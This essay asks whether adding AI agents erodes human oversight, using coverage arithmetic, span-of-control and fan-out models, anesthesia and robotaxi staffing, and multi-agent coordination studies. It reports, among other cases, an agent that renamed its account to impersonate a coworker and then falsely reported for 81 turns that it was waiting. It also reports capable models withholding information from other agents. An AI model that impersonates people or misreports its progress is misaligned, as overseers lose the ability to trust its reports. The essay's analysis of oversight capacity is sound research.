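# Does adding more AI agents to an organization erode human oversight?

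## What oversight capacity is and how it can shrink

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan a step, act through software tools, observe the result and repeat, with little human input at each step. Companies use agents to answer support tickets, write code, book travel and pull figures out of insurance documents. Human oversight means people monitoring what agents do, auditing what they did and correcting what went wrong. A company can copy an agent in minutes but needs far longer to train a reviewer, so the number of agents can quickly outgrow the number of reviewers. Whether that gap weakens people's control over the company depends on several quantities that people often confuse with one another.

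The loop matters for oversight because an agent chooses its actions while it runs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it has a loop. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." A programmer settles what an ordinary program will do before it runs, so a colleague can review it before release and then mostly leave it alone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that no test before release can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, so people have to judge its work during the run.

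### One agent, several agents, linked agents

The simplest case is a single agent with one job. For example, an IT help-desk agent reads incoming tickets, routes the unusual ones to the right team and resets passwords by itself. An organization can also have several such agents working independently. Its developers might use a coding agent while its finance team uses one that turns submitted documents into tables, and neither agent passes work to the other.

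Agents behave differently when they delegate to each other, because what one does depends on what another sent it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks the company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot forwards the request to a booking agent in plain prose that leaves out the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent makes its usual assumption that the traveler is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A reviewer who read only the chatbot's message, or only the booking, would have had little reason to object.

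This kind of delegation is still fairly rare. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 many companies had multiple agents but few deliberately connected them. The main exception is coding tools that launch helper agents. Independent agents can still interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase. The consultations were not a count of companies, but they suggest that for most companies, adding agents currently means adding separate streams of work to check.

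### What checking takes

Monitoring happens while the agent works. The person monitoring has to see the activity, have time to keep pace with it, and know the job well enough to notice when something is wrong. Auditing happens afterwards. It requires a trace, which is the recorded sequence of an agent's reasoning, messages, tool calls and results, and a competent person with the hours to read it. Correcting an agent requires the authority to overrule it and a working way to stop it or reverse what it did. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act writes such powers into law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists much the same conditions for a reviewer and describes approval without them as "largely formal".

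The ability to correct is easy to take for granted. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and asked of each whether it would have been enough to put the agent back into its state just before the first error. In 35 it would have been. In 56 the fault sat in a plan or policy that the restored agent would simply have followed again. (An AI model did the annotating, so the exact split deserves some caution.)

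Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't undo its effects outside itself. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that worked in a simulated software company and had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Rolling that agent back would leave the account renamed.

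Oversight capacity is the amount of agent activity that people can check well enough to catch serious errors in time to correct them.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Review coverage is the share of consequential agent actions that a person examines with care:

review coverage = (reviewers × careful reviews per reviewer per day) / (agents × consequential actions per agent per day)

A hypothetical company has 5 reviewers, who can each carefully review 60 actions a day, and 50 agents, which each take 40 consequential actions a day. The reviewers check 300 of the 2,000 actions, so coverage is 15%. If the company adds 50 agents and no reviewers, the reviewers still check 300 actions, but out of 4,000, and coverage drops to 7.5%. Restoring 15% coverage would take 10 reviewers, and checking every action would take 67.

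The reviewers could check 300 actions a day both before and after the expansion, so the new agents reduced the share of actions they could review but not their capacity. But if a manager required the same five people to sign off on all 4,000 actions, each person would have to complete 800 reviews in an eight-hour day instead of 60. The time for each review would fall from eight minutes to 36 seconds. Recorded coverage would be 100%, but hardly any of those reviews would be careful.

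The formula's inputs are also hard to define. Somebody has to decide which actions count as consequential, and a company can double its coverage by reclassifying half of them as inconsequential. The number of careful reviews per day is no easier to determine. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on oversight is either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument, which leaves a gap between the research and what people do at work.

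### Four things "erosion" can mean

People who say that agents erode oversight sometimes mean only that coverage per action falls, as it did at the invented company. This happens whenever agent activity grows faster than reviewing, regardless of how human attention works.

Others mean that each review gets worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users who approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention. The extreme case is oversight saturation, where agents produce more than reviewers can examine and review becomes a formality. A company can detect this decline, which coverage statistics miss, by planting known mistakes in the review queue and counting how many its reviewers catch, as Reid and colleagues recommend.

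An organization can also lose track of which agents it is running. An agent missing from the company's inventory gets no coverage, and nobody can calculate the share of agents covered without knowing the total. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers. Among those who had deployed or scaled AI at speed, 25% reported a loss of "visibility, control or agent permissions", which combines three different problems. Deloitte's *ai agents scaling faster* reports that about 80% of surveyed organizations lack mature governance for agents, which includes clear limits on what agents may decide, real-time monitoring and audit trails. Both figures are based on what managers believe about their own companies, and the second also depends heavily on what each respondent considers "mature".

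Finally, people can lose the skill to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues trace this concern to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, and so are less ready when it fails. A company could report excellent coverage for years while its staff were losing the skill to oversee.

Oversight capacity itself shrinks when reviews get worse, when the organization loses sight of its agents, and when people lose skills. Extra staff won't fix all of these problems. Hiring five reviewers would bring the invented company back to 15%, but it wouldn't help with an agent that nobody has listed, and it would do little for a reviewer who never learned to do the job by hand.

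### Why less coverage need not mean more harm

A company suffers from the errors that get through, and coverage is only one of the things that determine how many do:

errors missed = actions × error rate × (1 − share of errors that reviewers see × share of those that they catch)

Suppose 1% of the invented company's actions contain a serious error, and a careful review catches 80% of the errors in the actions reviewed. With 50 agents, there are 20 errors a day. If reviewers choose actions at random, they catch 2.4 of these errors on average, and 17.6 get through. With 100 agents, there are 40 errors a day, reviewers still catch 2.4 on average, and 37.6 get through.

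But if better agents err half as often, the 100 agents make 20 errors and 18.8 get through, about as many as at the start, with twice the work done. Alternatively, the company could keep the same agents and get better at choosing which actions people review. If a screening rule places 80% of the errors among the 300 actions that reviewers see, they catch 25.6 of the 40 errors and 14.4 get through. That is fewer than at the start, with half the original coverage. This result depends almost entirely on the screening rule, and a rule that good may not exist for many kinds of work.

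*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends targeted review. It treats approving every action as impossible once agents take long chains of actions, and calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some data on whether this is realistic. It covers nearly a million tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through software, by customers using the AI company's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the invented company's 100 agents would take 32 irreversible actions a day, and five reviewers could study every one in a morning. The true share among *consequential* actions is probably higher, since tool calls include many trivial ones. Anthropic's own model also classified the calls.

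Anthropic also tracked its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent, from August to December 2025. Human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. This is decent evidence that less intervention can accompany better results. It is weaker evidence about harm, because an agent can damage something while completing a task, and because Anthropic was measuring its own product, used by its own employees.

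An agent that makes few errors in one setting may make more in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had an agent run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money. With improved models, better oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO", the shop did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

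### How companies supervise agents now

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 had systems in production or pilot use. Among these deployed agents, 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. Pan and colleagues describe human evaluation, in which experts, operators or users check the outputs, as the main evaluation method for 74%. However, respondents could choose several methods, and 52% chose evaluation by another language model, so it is safer to say that 74% use human checks. Only 60 people answered the question about steps and 31 the one about evaluation, and the sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks.

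Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had given their agents a fixed workflow. One agent writes bug reports for engineers and cannot change the live system. Some teams have a second model score each answer, then send the doubtful ones and a random sample of the confident ones for checking, with the doubtful ones going to an expert. This is the kind of targeted review that the arithmetic supports. Often the user is the checker, since 92.5% of the surveyed agents serve people directly. In those cases the number of reviewers grows with use, unlike a fixed pool of five, but users in a hurry may not review carefully.

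Agents have been running for longer since then. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, though the median stayed around 45 seconds. Stopping every few steps gets awkward on long tasks. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of 695 incidents, observes that practitioners often have to choose between approving every step and seeing only the final result.

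In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of customers' tool calls, but the figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they actively monitor the agent instead of approving each step. That seems plausible, although an interruption only proves that the user noticed that particular problem.

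Surveys from later in 2026 differ on how much autonomy organizations give AI. Stack Overflow's *agents on a leash agentic ai remains mostly monitored at work* (2026) reports that the share of technologists using agents at work rose from 31% to 59% in a year, but that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, adds that 60% of the 1,100 respondents said their agents cannot make unapproved system changes. By contrast, more than half of the decision-makers in the November survey that Pogorelec reports said their AI can act without routine review or finish whole processes without approval. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the decision-makers all work at companies with over $500 million in revenue and their answers cover predictive analytics and older process automation as well as agents.

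In *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, Plumb (2026) reports that 56% of surveyed companies with autonomous agents in August allowed some changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Differences in who answered the survey probably explain part of the 19-point drop in one month.

All these figures describe supervision per agent, session or tool call. A company's coverage also depends on how many agents each reviewer watches.

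## How many agents one person can supervise

Each reviewer at the hypothetical company could carefully check everything one and a half agents do, but has to cover ten. Managers faced a version of this problem with human subordinates long before AI. They call the number of subordinates one supervisor directs the span of control.

### Counting relationships

In *Relationship in Organization* (1937), the management consultant V. A. Graicunas made the best-known attempt to calculate a limit. He argued that supervisors underestimate their load because they count only their dealings with each subordinate individually. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he also has to deal with them as a pair, and each may behave differently when the other is present. Tom also has to keep in mind what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick, since they will have to work together when he is away. That makes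 six relationships for two subordinates.

For *n* subordinates, the count has three parts:

- *n* direct relationships, one with each subordinate
- *n*(*n* − 1) cross relationships between subordinates, with each direction counted separately
- *n*(2^(*n*−1) − 1) group relationships, which pair the supervisor with every possible group, counted once for each member

For *n* subordinates, the total number of relationships is *n*(2^(*n*−1) + *n* − 1). Five subordinates give 5 + 20 + 75 = 100 relationships, and eight give 8 + 56 + 1,016 = 1,080.

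These figures count possible relationships and don't measure how often a group meets or how much attention it takes. The 1,016 group relationships in a team of eight come from only 247 different groups, each counted once for each member, and most of those groups may never meet. Graicunas also offered a second version that counts each pair and each group only once, which gives 41 relationships for five subordinates and 283 for eight. He preferred the larger count because he had no way to weigh the different kinds of relationship against each other.

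Graicunas concluded that a supervisor should have at most five subordinates and probably only four. This limit comes from an assumption rather than from the formula. He assumed that one person can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships, exactly the numbers that four subordinates produce. His other support was military custom and the observation that most people can repeat no more than six digits after hearing them once.

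Graicunas's exception is more useful for thinking about AI agents. He wrote that supervisors can handle more people when the subordinates' work doesn't overlap, as with routine jobs or company branches in distant places. A British division commander in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led similar infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. Eight agents that never touch each other's work would give their supervisor eight relationships to manage instead of 1,080, while eight agents editing the same codebase would be closer to the case that worried Graicunas. Most companies currently run separate agents, so their supervisors are probably limited more by the time each agent needs than by the number of possible combinations.

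Later research didn't find a universal number either. Ouchi and Dowling (1974), in *Defining the Span of Control*, showed that different definitions of the span produce very different averages and different correlations with other features of an organization. The same problem arises with agents: a developer with three open coding sessions, each of which has launched four helper agents, is supervising either three agents or 15, depending on the definition. Zoller and Muldoon (2020), in *Journey of a concept*, attribute the decline of this research partly to the many factors that affect the span, which made it very hard to study.

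The limited evidence suggests that the best span depends on the work. Across 678 Texas school districts in the mid-1990s, the span of control affected students' performance most when the districts' task was moderately difficult. A mathematical model in *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* implies that spans should widen towards the bottom of an organization, but become more even as saving time matters more and saving wages matters less. This roughly fits the evidence that businesses have wider spans at lower levels while armies have more uniform ones.

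The right span also depends on what the organization is trying to achieve, according to work by Theobald and Nicholson-Crotty (2005) cited in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). A company that wants its agents to close as many support tickets as possible could accept a wider span than one that mainly wants to avoid wrong refunds. Tomašev and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that when people oversee AI agents, critical tasks may justify closer and more expensive oversight, and that the best span also depends on how capable and reliable the agents and their overseers are. They call it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate, but they don't offer a number.

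### Fan-out

In 2003, robotics researchers Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a way to estimate fan-out, the number of robots that one operator can keep working. Their estimate depends on how long each robot can run alone and how long it needs the operator's attention.

Suppose an agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of its supervisor's time. During those 12 minutes, the supervisor can attend to four other agents for three minutes each. By then the first agent needs attention again, so the supervisor can keep five agents going. If NT is the time an agent runs alone and IT is the attention it needs, the number of agents is:

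N = NT/IT + 1

This assumes that the supervisor turns to each agent the moment it needs help. Mary Cummings and her colleagues, who studied operators controlling several unmanned aircraft, added the time that a machine spends waiting (WT). A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. The corrected formula is:

N = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

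With one minute of waiting, the supervisor in the example can handle 12/(3 + 1) + 1 = 4 agents instead of 5. The table shows how the number of agents changes when the other times change.

| Case | Minutes alone | Minutes of attention | Minutes waiting | Agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 12 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Agents wait for attention | 12 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Runs double, checking stays the same | 24 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
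| Runs and checking both double | 24 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Runs double, checking quadruples | 24 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Supervisor rushes each check | 12 | 1 | 0 | 13 |

Agents have been running alone for longer, but this lets each person supervise more of them only if the time needed for checking grows more slowly than the length of the runs. As the table shows, if an agent that runs for twice as long also produces twice as much to check, the supervisor can still handle only five. If a long run is harder to review than two short ones, for example because an early mistake affects everything after it, the supervisor can handle fewer.

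If a supervisor reads everything, checking time grows with the length of the run and exceeds it. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) cite estimates in *ParallelPilot* that coding agents write about 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while an average adult reads about five. Each minute of agent writing therefore takes more than six minutes to read. By the formula, this supervisor has a fan-out of about 1.2, so supervising one agent is close to a full-time job. Agents also spend time running tests and waiting for other software, so the real fan-out is probably somewhat higher. But supervising even three or four agents usually means leaving much of their output unread.

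How many agents one person can supervise depends partly on how easily their work can be checked. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a mathematical proof or formally verified code can be checked automatically, while open-ended research needs expensive human scrutiny. A person could reasonably supervise many agents producing proofs or verified code without reading much of what they write.

The formula is seriously limited as a guide to oversight because it measures whether the machines stay busy, not whether anybody catches their mistakes. In the last row of the table, cutting each check from three minutes to one raises the span from five agents to 13. A supervisor with approval fatigue who clicked "approve" after five seconds would appear able to supervise far more agents still.

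This estimate is optimistic even as a measure of how busy the supervisor is. Five agents that each need three minutes in every 15 take up all of the supervisor's time, so the schedule works only if they finish one after another. If running and checking times instead vary randomly around the same averages (with exponential distributions, a common assumption in queueing theory), each of the five agents waits an average of 3.7 minutes per cycle, even though the supervisor is idle about 20% of the time. With eight agents, the average wait is almost ten minutes. The number of agents working at any moment rises only from 3.2 to 3.9, because agents spend more of their time in the queue.

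If agents stop until someone attends to them, the wait wastes money but is otherwise fairly harmless. But many software agents keep working while their supervisor is busy elsewhere, for example by sending emails or changing records, so a ten-minute wait is ten more minutes in which they can build on a mistake.

### What happened when developers ran more agents

Programmers who run several coding agents at once provide some of the most direct evidence on AI agents. In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft Research who did this regularly. Most worked with two to four sessions at once, and the most common setup was three, reported by eight of the 14. Each person's maximum was usually between three and eight. One person described assigning small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions, which fits Graicunas's exception for separate work.

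All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took effort. One said that after a while "it'd be over your brain, fried quickly". Another focused on a second window and then couldn't remember what they had asked the agent in the first to do. Errors and requests for clarification needed an immediate response, but people missed these signals most often, so agents sat waiting for answers. Cummings's correction includes this waiting time, which in these cases came from people not noticing the signals.

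Most of the developers had also found on their own that overlapping tasks are harder to supervise. Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. One who let sessions overlap in the same codebase found that reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one at a time would have.

The researchers then built a tool, ParallelPilot, to reduce this burden. It has three parts:

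- a planner that shows which tasks depend on each other or would change the same file
- a logger that records and summarizes each session
- a dashboard that shows which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer

In August, the researchers tested ParallelPilot on 16 developers from the same company. Each developer spent 20 minutes on each of two small software projects, one with ParallelPilot and one with only GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so each person served as their own comparison. The researchers varied which project and which condition came first, so that practice or an easier project wouldn't favor the tool. Each project had six tickets, or small programming tasks. Two required changes to the same file, two had to be done in order, and two were independent.

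| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Developers who finished all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
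| Interventions redirected the agent successfully (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The first four rows come from logs and recordings, and the last four are the developers' own ratings. Throughput rose by 63%, and the average developer used about one more agent at peak. Developers said they would be comfortable supervising 4.0 agents in future with ParallelPilot, compared with 2.56 without it. But the small increases in the last two rows were not statistically significant, and neither were the changes in how much developers trusted the output or how confident they felt about intervening. Asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine of the 16 developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

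The experiment had only 16 developers, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement in control. But the same developers reported a very large improvement in noticing when an agent needed them, and hardly any in their ability to correct the problem.

One possible reason comes from the interviews, in which some developers said that checking each session by hand was tedious but kept them familiar with the work. When the dashboard did the tracking, one described "giving up my internal representation" and another admitted to "not thinking as hard". A third felt inclined to keep moving forward and ask the agents fewer follow-up questions. If this is right, a dashboard can reduce waiting time while making it harder to intervene, because the supervisor has to work out what the agent has been doing before correcting it.

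The experiment is weak evidence of how many agents people can supervise well. The developers didn't have to review the code or merge it into a larger codebase, and the researchers checked only that the completed tickets matched real changes. The experiment therefore left out most of the attention time in the fan-out formula. A developer who had to review all six changes properly might run fewer than 3.25 agents, with or without the dashboard. The 20-minute sessions were also too short to show what happens when someone returns to an agent's work after a break and has forgotten the details.

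The tasks also left little room for the peak to go much higher than 3.25 agents. Only four of the six tickets could sensibly run at the same time, since one ticket in each of the two linked pairs had to wait for the other. Of the 16 participants, 15 described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. With the tool, participants reached about the number that the experienced developers in the interviews were already running without it.

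### Anesthesiologists

Medicine has better data on how outcomes change when a supervisor supervises more work at once. In the United States, an anesthesiologist often oversees several operations at the same time, while a nurse anesthetist, a trainee doctor or an assistant stays with each patient. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns, Saager and colleagues, JAMA Surgery, 2022) compared the outcomes of 578,815 patients who had major surgery at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. It grouped the patients by the average number of operations the anesthesiologist was covering at the time and, after adjusting for differences in risk, compared how many in each group died within 30 days or had one of six types of major complication.

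| Operations covered at once | Patients who died or had a major complication |
|---|---:|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 5.75% |

The difference between the first and last rows is about seven extra patients per 1,000. The study was observational, so hospitals or shifts with higher ratios may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. But the risk rises at each step, and a plausible explanation is that two patients can get into trouble at the same time.

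The most useful lesson for companies with AI agents is that this harm would be hard to notice. An anesthesiologist who moved from two operations to four would still see about 94% of patients have no major complication. No individual doctor could detect a change of 0.7 percentage points from experience, and measuring it took records from hundreds of thousands of operations. A company that doubles the number of agents per supervisor and sees no obvious disaster in the first few months has therefore learned very little about whether its oversight got worse.

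The ratios used in anesthesiology don't transfer to software agents. An anesthesiologist covering four operations supervises four trained clinicians, each of whom watches one patient continuously and can act before the anesthesiologist arrives. Most software agents have nobody in that position, which might be a reason to give each supervisor fewer of them. The lower stakes are a reason to allow more. Mistakes in software are usually less deadly and often easier to reverse, so an agent drafting internal reports doesn't need the same supervision as a patient under anesthesia.

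### Driverless cars

Robotaxi companies have far wider spans. In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one worker for roughly 43 cars. The ratio for cars on the road is lower because some of the fleet is always parked or charging.

In November 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors later shut down, said that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The fan-out formula gives 25 cars per assistant if each car needs attention 4% of the time, and 50 if it needs attention 2% of the time. Cruise therefore employed more assistants than the formula requires, which makes sense because several cars may ask for help at once and a car that waits too long can block a street.

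One assistant can cover this many cars because assistants don't monitor everything the cars do. A Waymo car sends an assistant a question when it is unsure, for example about how to get past a closed lane. The car still does the driving after the assistant answers, and if no answer comes, it can usually slow down or stop. The ratio also leaves out other people who keep the service running. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers for every car, compared with one assistant for every 15 or 20 cars.

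Companies can copy parts of this arrangement for software agents. An agent can pause and ask before it does something unusual, and a supervisor who only answers questions can cover many more agents than one who reviews every action. Foster calls the rules for when an agent should pause "escalation policies", and notes that they have to balance the burden of interrupting people against the risk of letting the agent continue.

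But this only works if the agent recognizes that it needs help. In October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Remote assistants couldn't help because the car had misread the problem and it was over within seconds. Software agents can also fail without asking for help, like the agent that renamed itself after a coworker.

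Stopping is also less reliably safe for software agents than for cars. A car that can't work out what to do is usually safer parked than moving, but an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave both copies unusable. Driving emergencies are also easier to define than bad legal summaries or subtly wrong financial forecasts. An agent may produce a bad summary or forecast without asking for help, so its supervisor would have to find the mistake by checking the work.

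## How coordination costs grow as agents are added

The fan-out formula treats every agent as a separate job for its supervisor. But agents that share a job also have to exchange information and combine their results, which takes time and causes errors. This burden is called coordination overhead, and the best-known argument about it comes from software projects staffed by people.

### Brooks's law

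Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Managers who add staff assume that people and months are interchangeable. One reason they aren't is that experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers. Training is mostly unnecessary for AI agents, since a copy of an agent already knows whatever the original knew.

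The other reason is communication. Each of *n* workers can pair up with *n* − 1 others, and halving the total avoids counting each pair twice:

links = *n*(*n* − 1)/2

Ten workers have 45 possible links and 50 workers have 1,225, so five times the workers means about 27 times the links. (Graicunas counted each pair in both directions.) The entry *Brooks's Law* in a dictionary of programmers' slang says that the expected gain from dividing work among *n* workers grows with *n*, while the cost of coordinating and merging their work grows with *n*².

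Suppose every pair of workers has to talk for 12 minutes a day, which takes 24 minutes of working time, 12 from each worker. In an eight-hour day, ten workers together spend 2.25 worker-days talking and have 7.75 left for the project. Twenty workers have 10.5 worker-days left. Forty workers have only one left, because each of them spends 7.8 hours talking.

Brooks specified that this only happens if every part of the work depends on every other part. He also described tasks that adding workers can't speed up, because each step has to wait for the one before. His example was pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it.

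### What a hierarchy saves and what it costs

If all communication goes through one coordinator, *n* workers, including the coordinator, need only *n* − 1 links. That is 9 links for 10 workers and 49 for 50. The same count holds for a hierarchy with several levels, as long as everyone below the top has exactly one manager.

One drawback is that workers receive only the information about each other's work that the coordinator passes on. Wang and colleagues' collection of failed runs includes 59 from a system in which a manager agent assembles a group of specialists. In ten of them, the manager gave the group a garbled description of the task or a different task, so the specialists never received the real question. In some of these runs, a checking agent then approved a correct-looking answer to the wrong problem.

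A hierarchy also creates a single point of failure. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs by a system with a central orchestrator. In 26, the model provider's content filter ended the run by blocking one of the orchestrator's requests. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. Both collections contain only failures, so they can't show how often hierarchies break down.

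Reducing the number of links between agents doesn't always save tokens or time. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) presents a hub-and-spoke system modeled on Brooks's remedy, a "surgical team" of specialists around a coordinator. On five web development tasks, the system made fewer model calls than MetaGPT, an older multi-agent system (10 compared with 15), but used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long. It delivered 84% of the required functions, compared with MetaGPT's 51%. In a comparison with Claude Code, it delivered slightly more of the functions (85.7% compared with 82.0%) with about the same number of tokens, but took a third longer.

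Wu and colleagues also ran a simpler system with 1 to 32 agents. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, while total tokens kept rising. This is weak evidence that eight is a good team size, because tokens per agent don't measure whether the eighth agent improved the application.

### When several agents beat one

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much more controlled comparison. They gave single agents and teams the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so a team had to share what a single agent got to itself. They tested five arrangements:

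- a single agent
- independent agents, which attempt the same task without communicating, after which the system joins their outputs together without comparing them
- a centralized team, in which an orchestrator directs the other agents and checks their results
- a decentralized team, whose members debate with each other
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct communication

Most teams had three working agents. The researchers tested every arrangement with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and with eight of those models on two more, for 260 configurations in all. The table shows the average success rate of single agents and the relative change in that rate with two kinds of team.

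| Task | Single agent | Centralized team | Independent agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read regulatory filings while another reads the news, and an orchestrator can combine what they find. Centralized teams raised the success rate on this work from 34.9% to 63.1%. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the last, so orchestrators invented subtasks, such as having one agent check an inventory that every agent could already see. Averaged over all six benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but that average is no use for deciding whether to use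 a team.

Coordination added many rounds of reasoning. A single agent needed 7.2 rounds on average, a centralized team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of rounds grows with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, which is slower than the quadratic growth Brooks described but much faster than linear. They fitted this curve to a handful of averages from small teams, so their projection of 157 rounds for ten agents is little more than a guess.

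They also found that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 cases on the software engineering and command-line benchmarks. But on the office tasks, decentralized teams did 5.6% better than single agents, even though single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. The result that corresponds to the 45% rule, that a strong single agent reduces the benefit of adding more agents, fails the paper's strictest test (p = 0.105). The result that passes shows only that success is higher on tasks where a single agent already does well. The 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems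 about right.

### How errors spread with and without a coordinator

According to Kim and colleagues, independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, while centralized teams amplified them 4.4-fold. These figures, estimated from the tokens in the agents' logs, measure how much extra work coordination failures caused rather than how often the agents failed.

The difference in failed tasks was much smaller. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time, centralized teams 53.7%, and independent agents 63.0%, or about 18% more often than single agents. A coordinator eliminated nearly all of that increase. It helped most with omissions. Independent agents left out information they had already established at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 8.3% for centralized teams. More elaborate coordination led to more misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures, which occurred at a rate of 1.8% in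 centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrids.

### Do stronger models coordinate better?

Kim and colleagues repeated the web research test with three newer models from late 2025. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 45% of tasks alone and 48% with its best team arrangement. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% alone to 50% with its best team, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. Teams can therefore still help newer models, although these figures overstate the benefit because they use the best of four arrangements, picked after seeing the results. The formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to the older models predicted that the hybrid arrangement would work best for all three, but it was best for none of them.

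Other work is less encouraging. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), researchers told agents to maximize their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several of the more capable models withheld information from other agents, although they gained nothing by it. These models are also no longer the strongest available, but the results are a reason not to assume that coordination improves automatically as models do.

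### The attention tax and the handoff tax

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) offers a theory of when dividing a task helps. An agent working through a long task accumulates a record of what it has done, and models tend to make more mistakes as this record grows. Handing the task to a new agent with a short summary solves that problem, but the summary may leave something out.

Their model has these main variables:

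- *L* is the number of steps in the task.
- *k* is the number of tokens that each step adds to the record.
- *s* is the length of the summary that a fresh agent receives.
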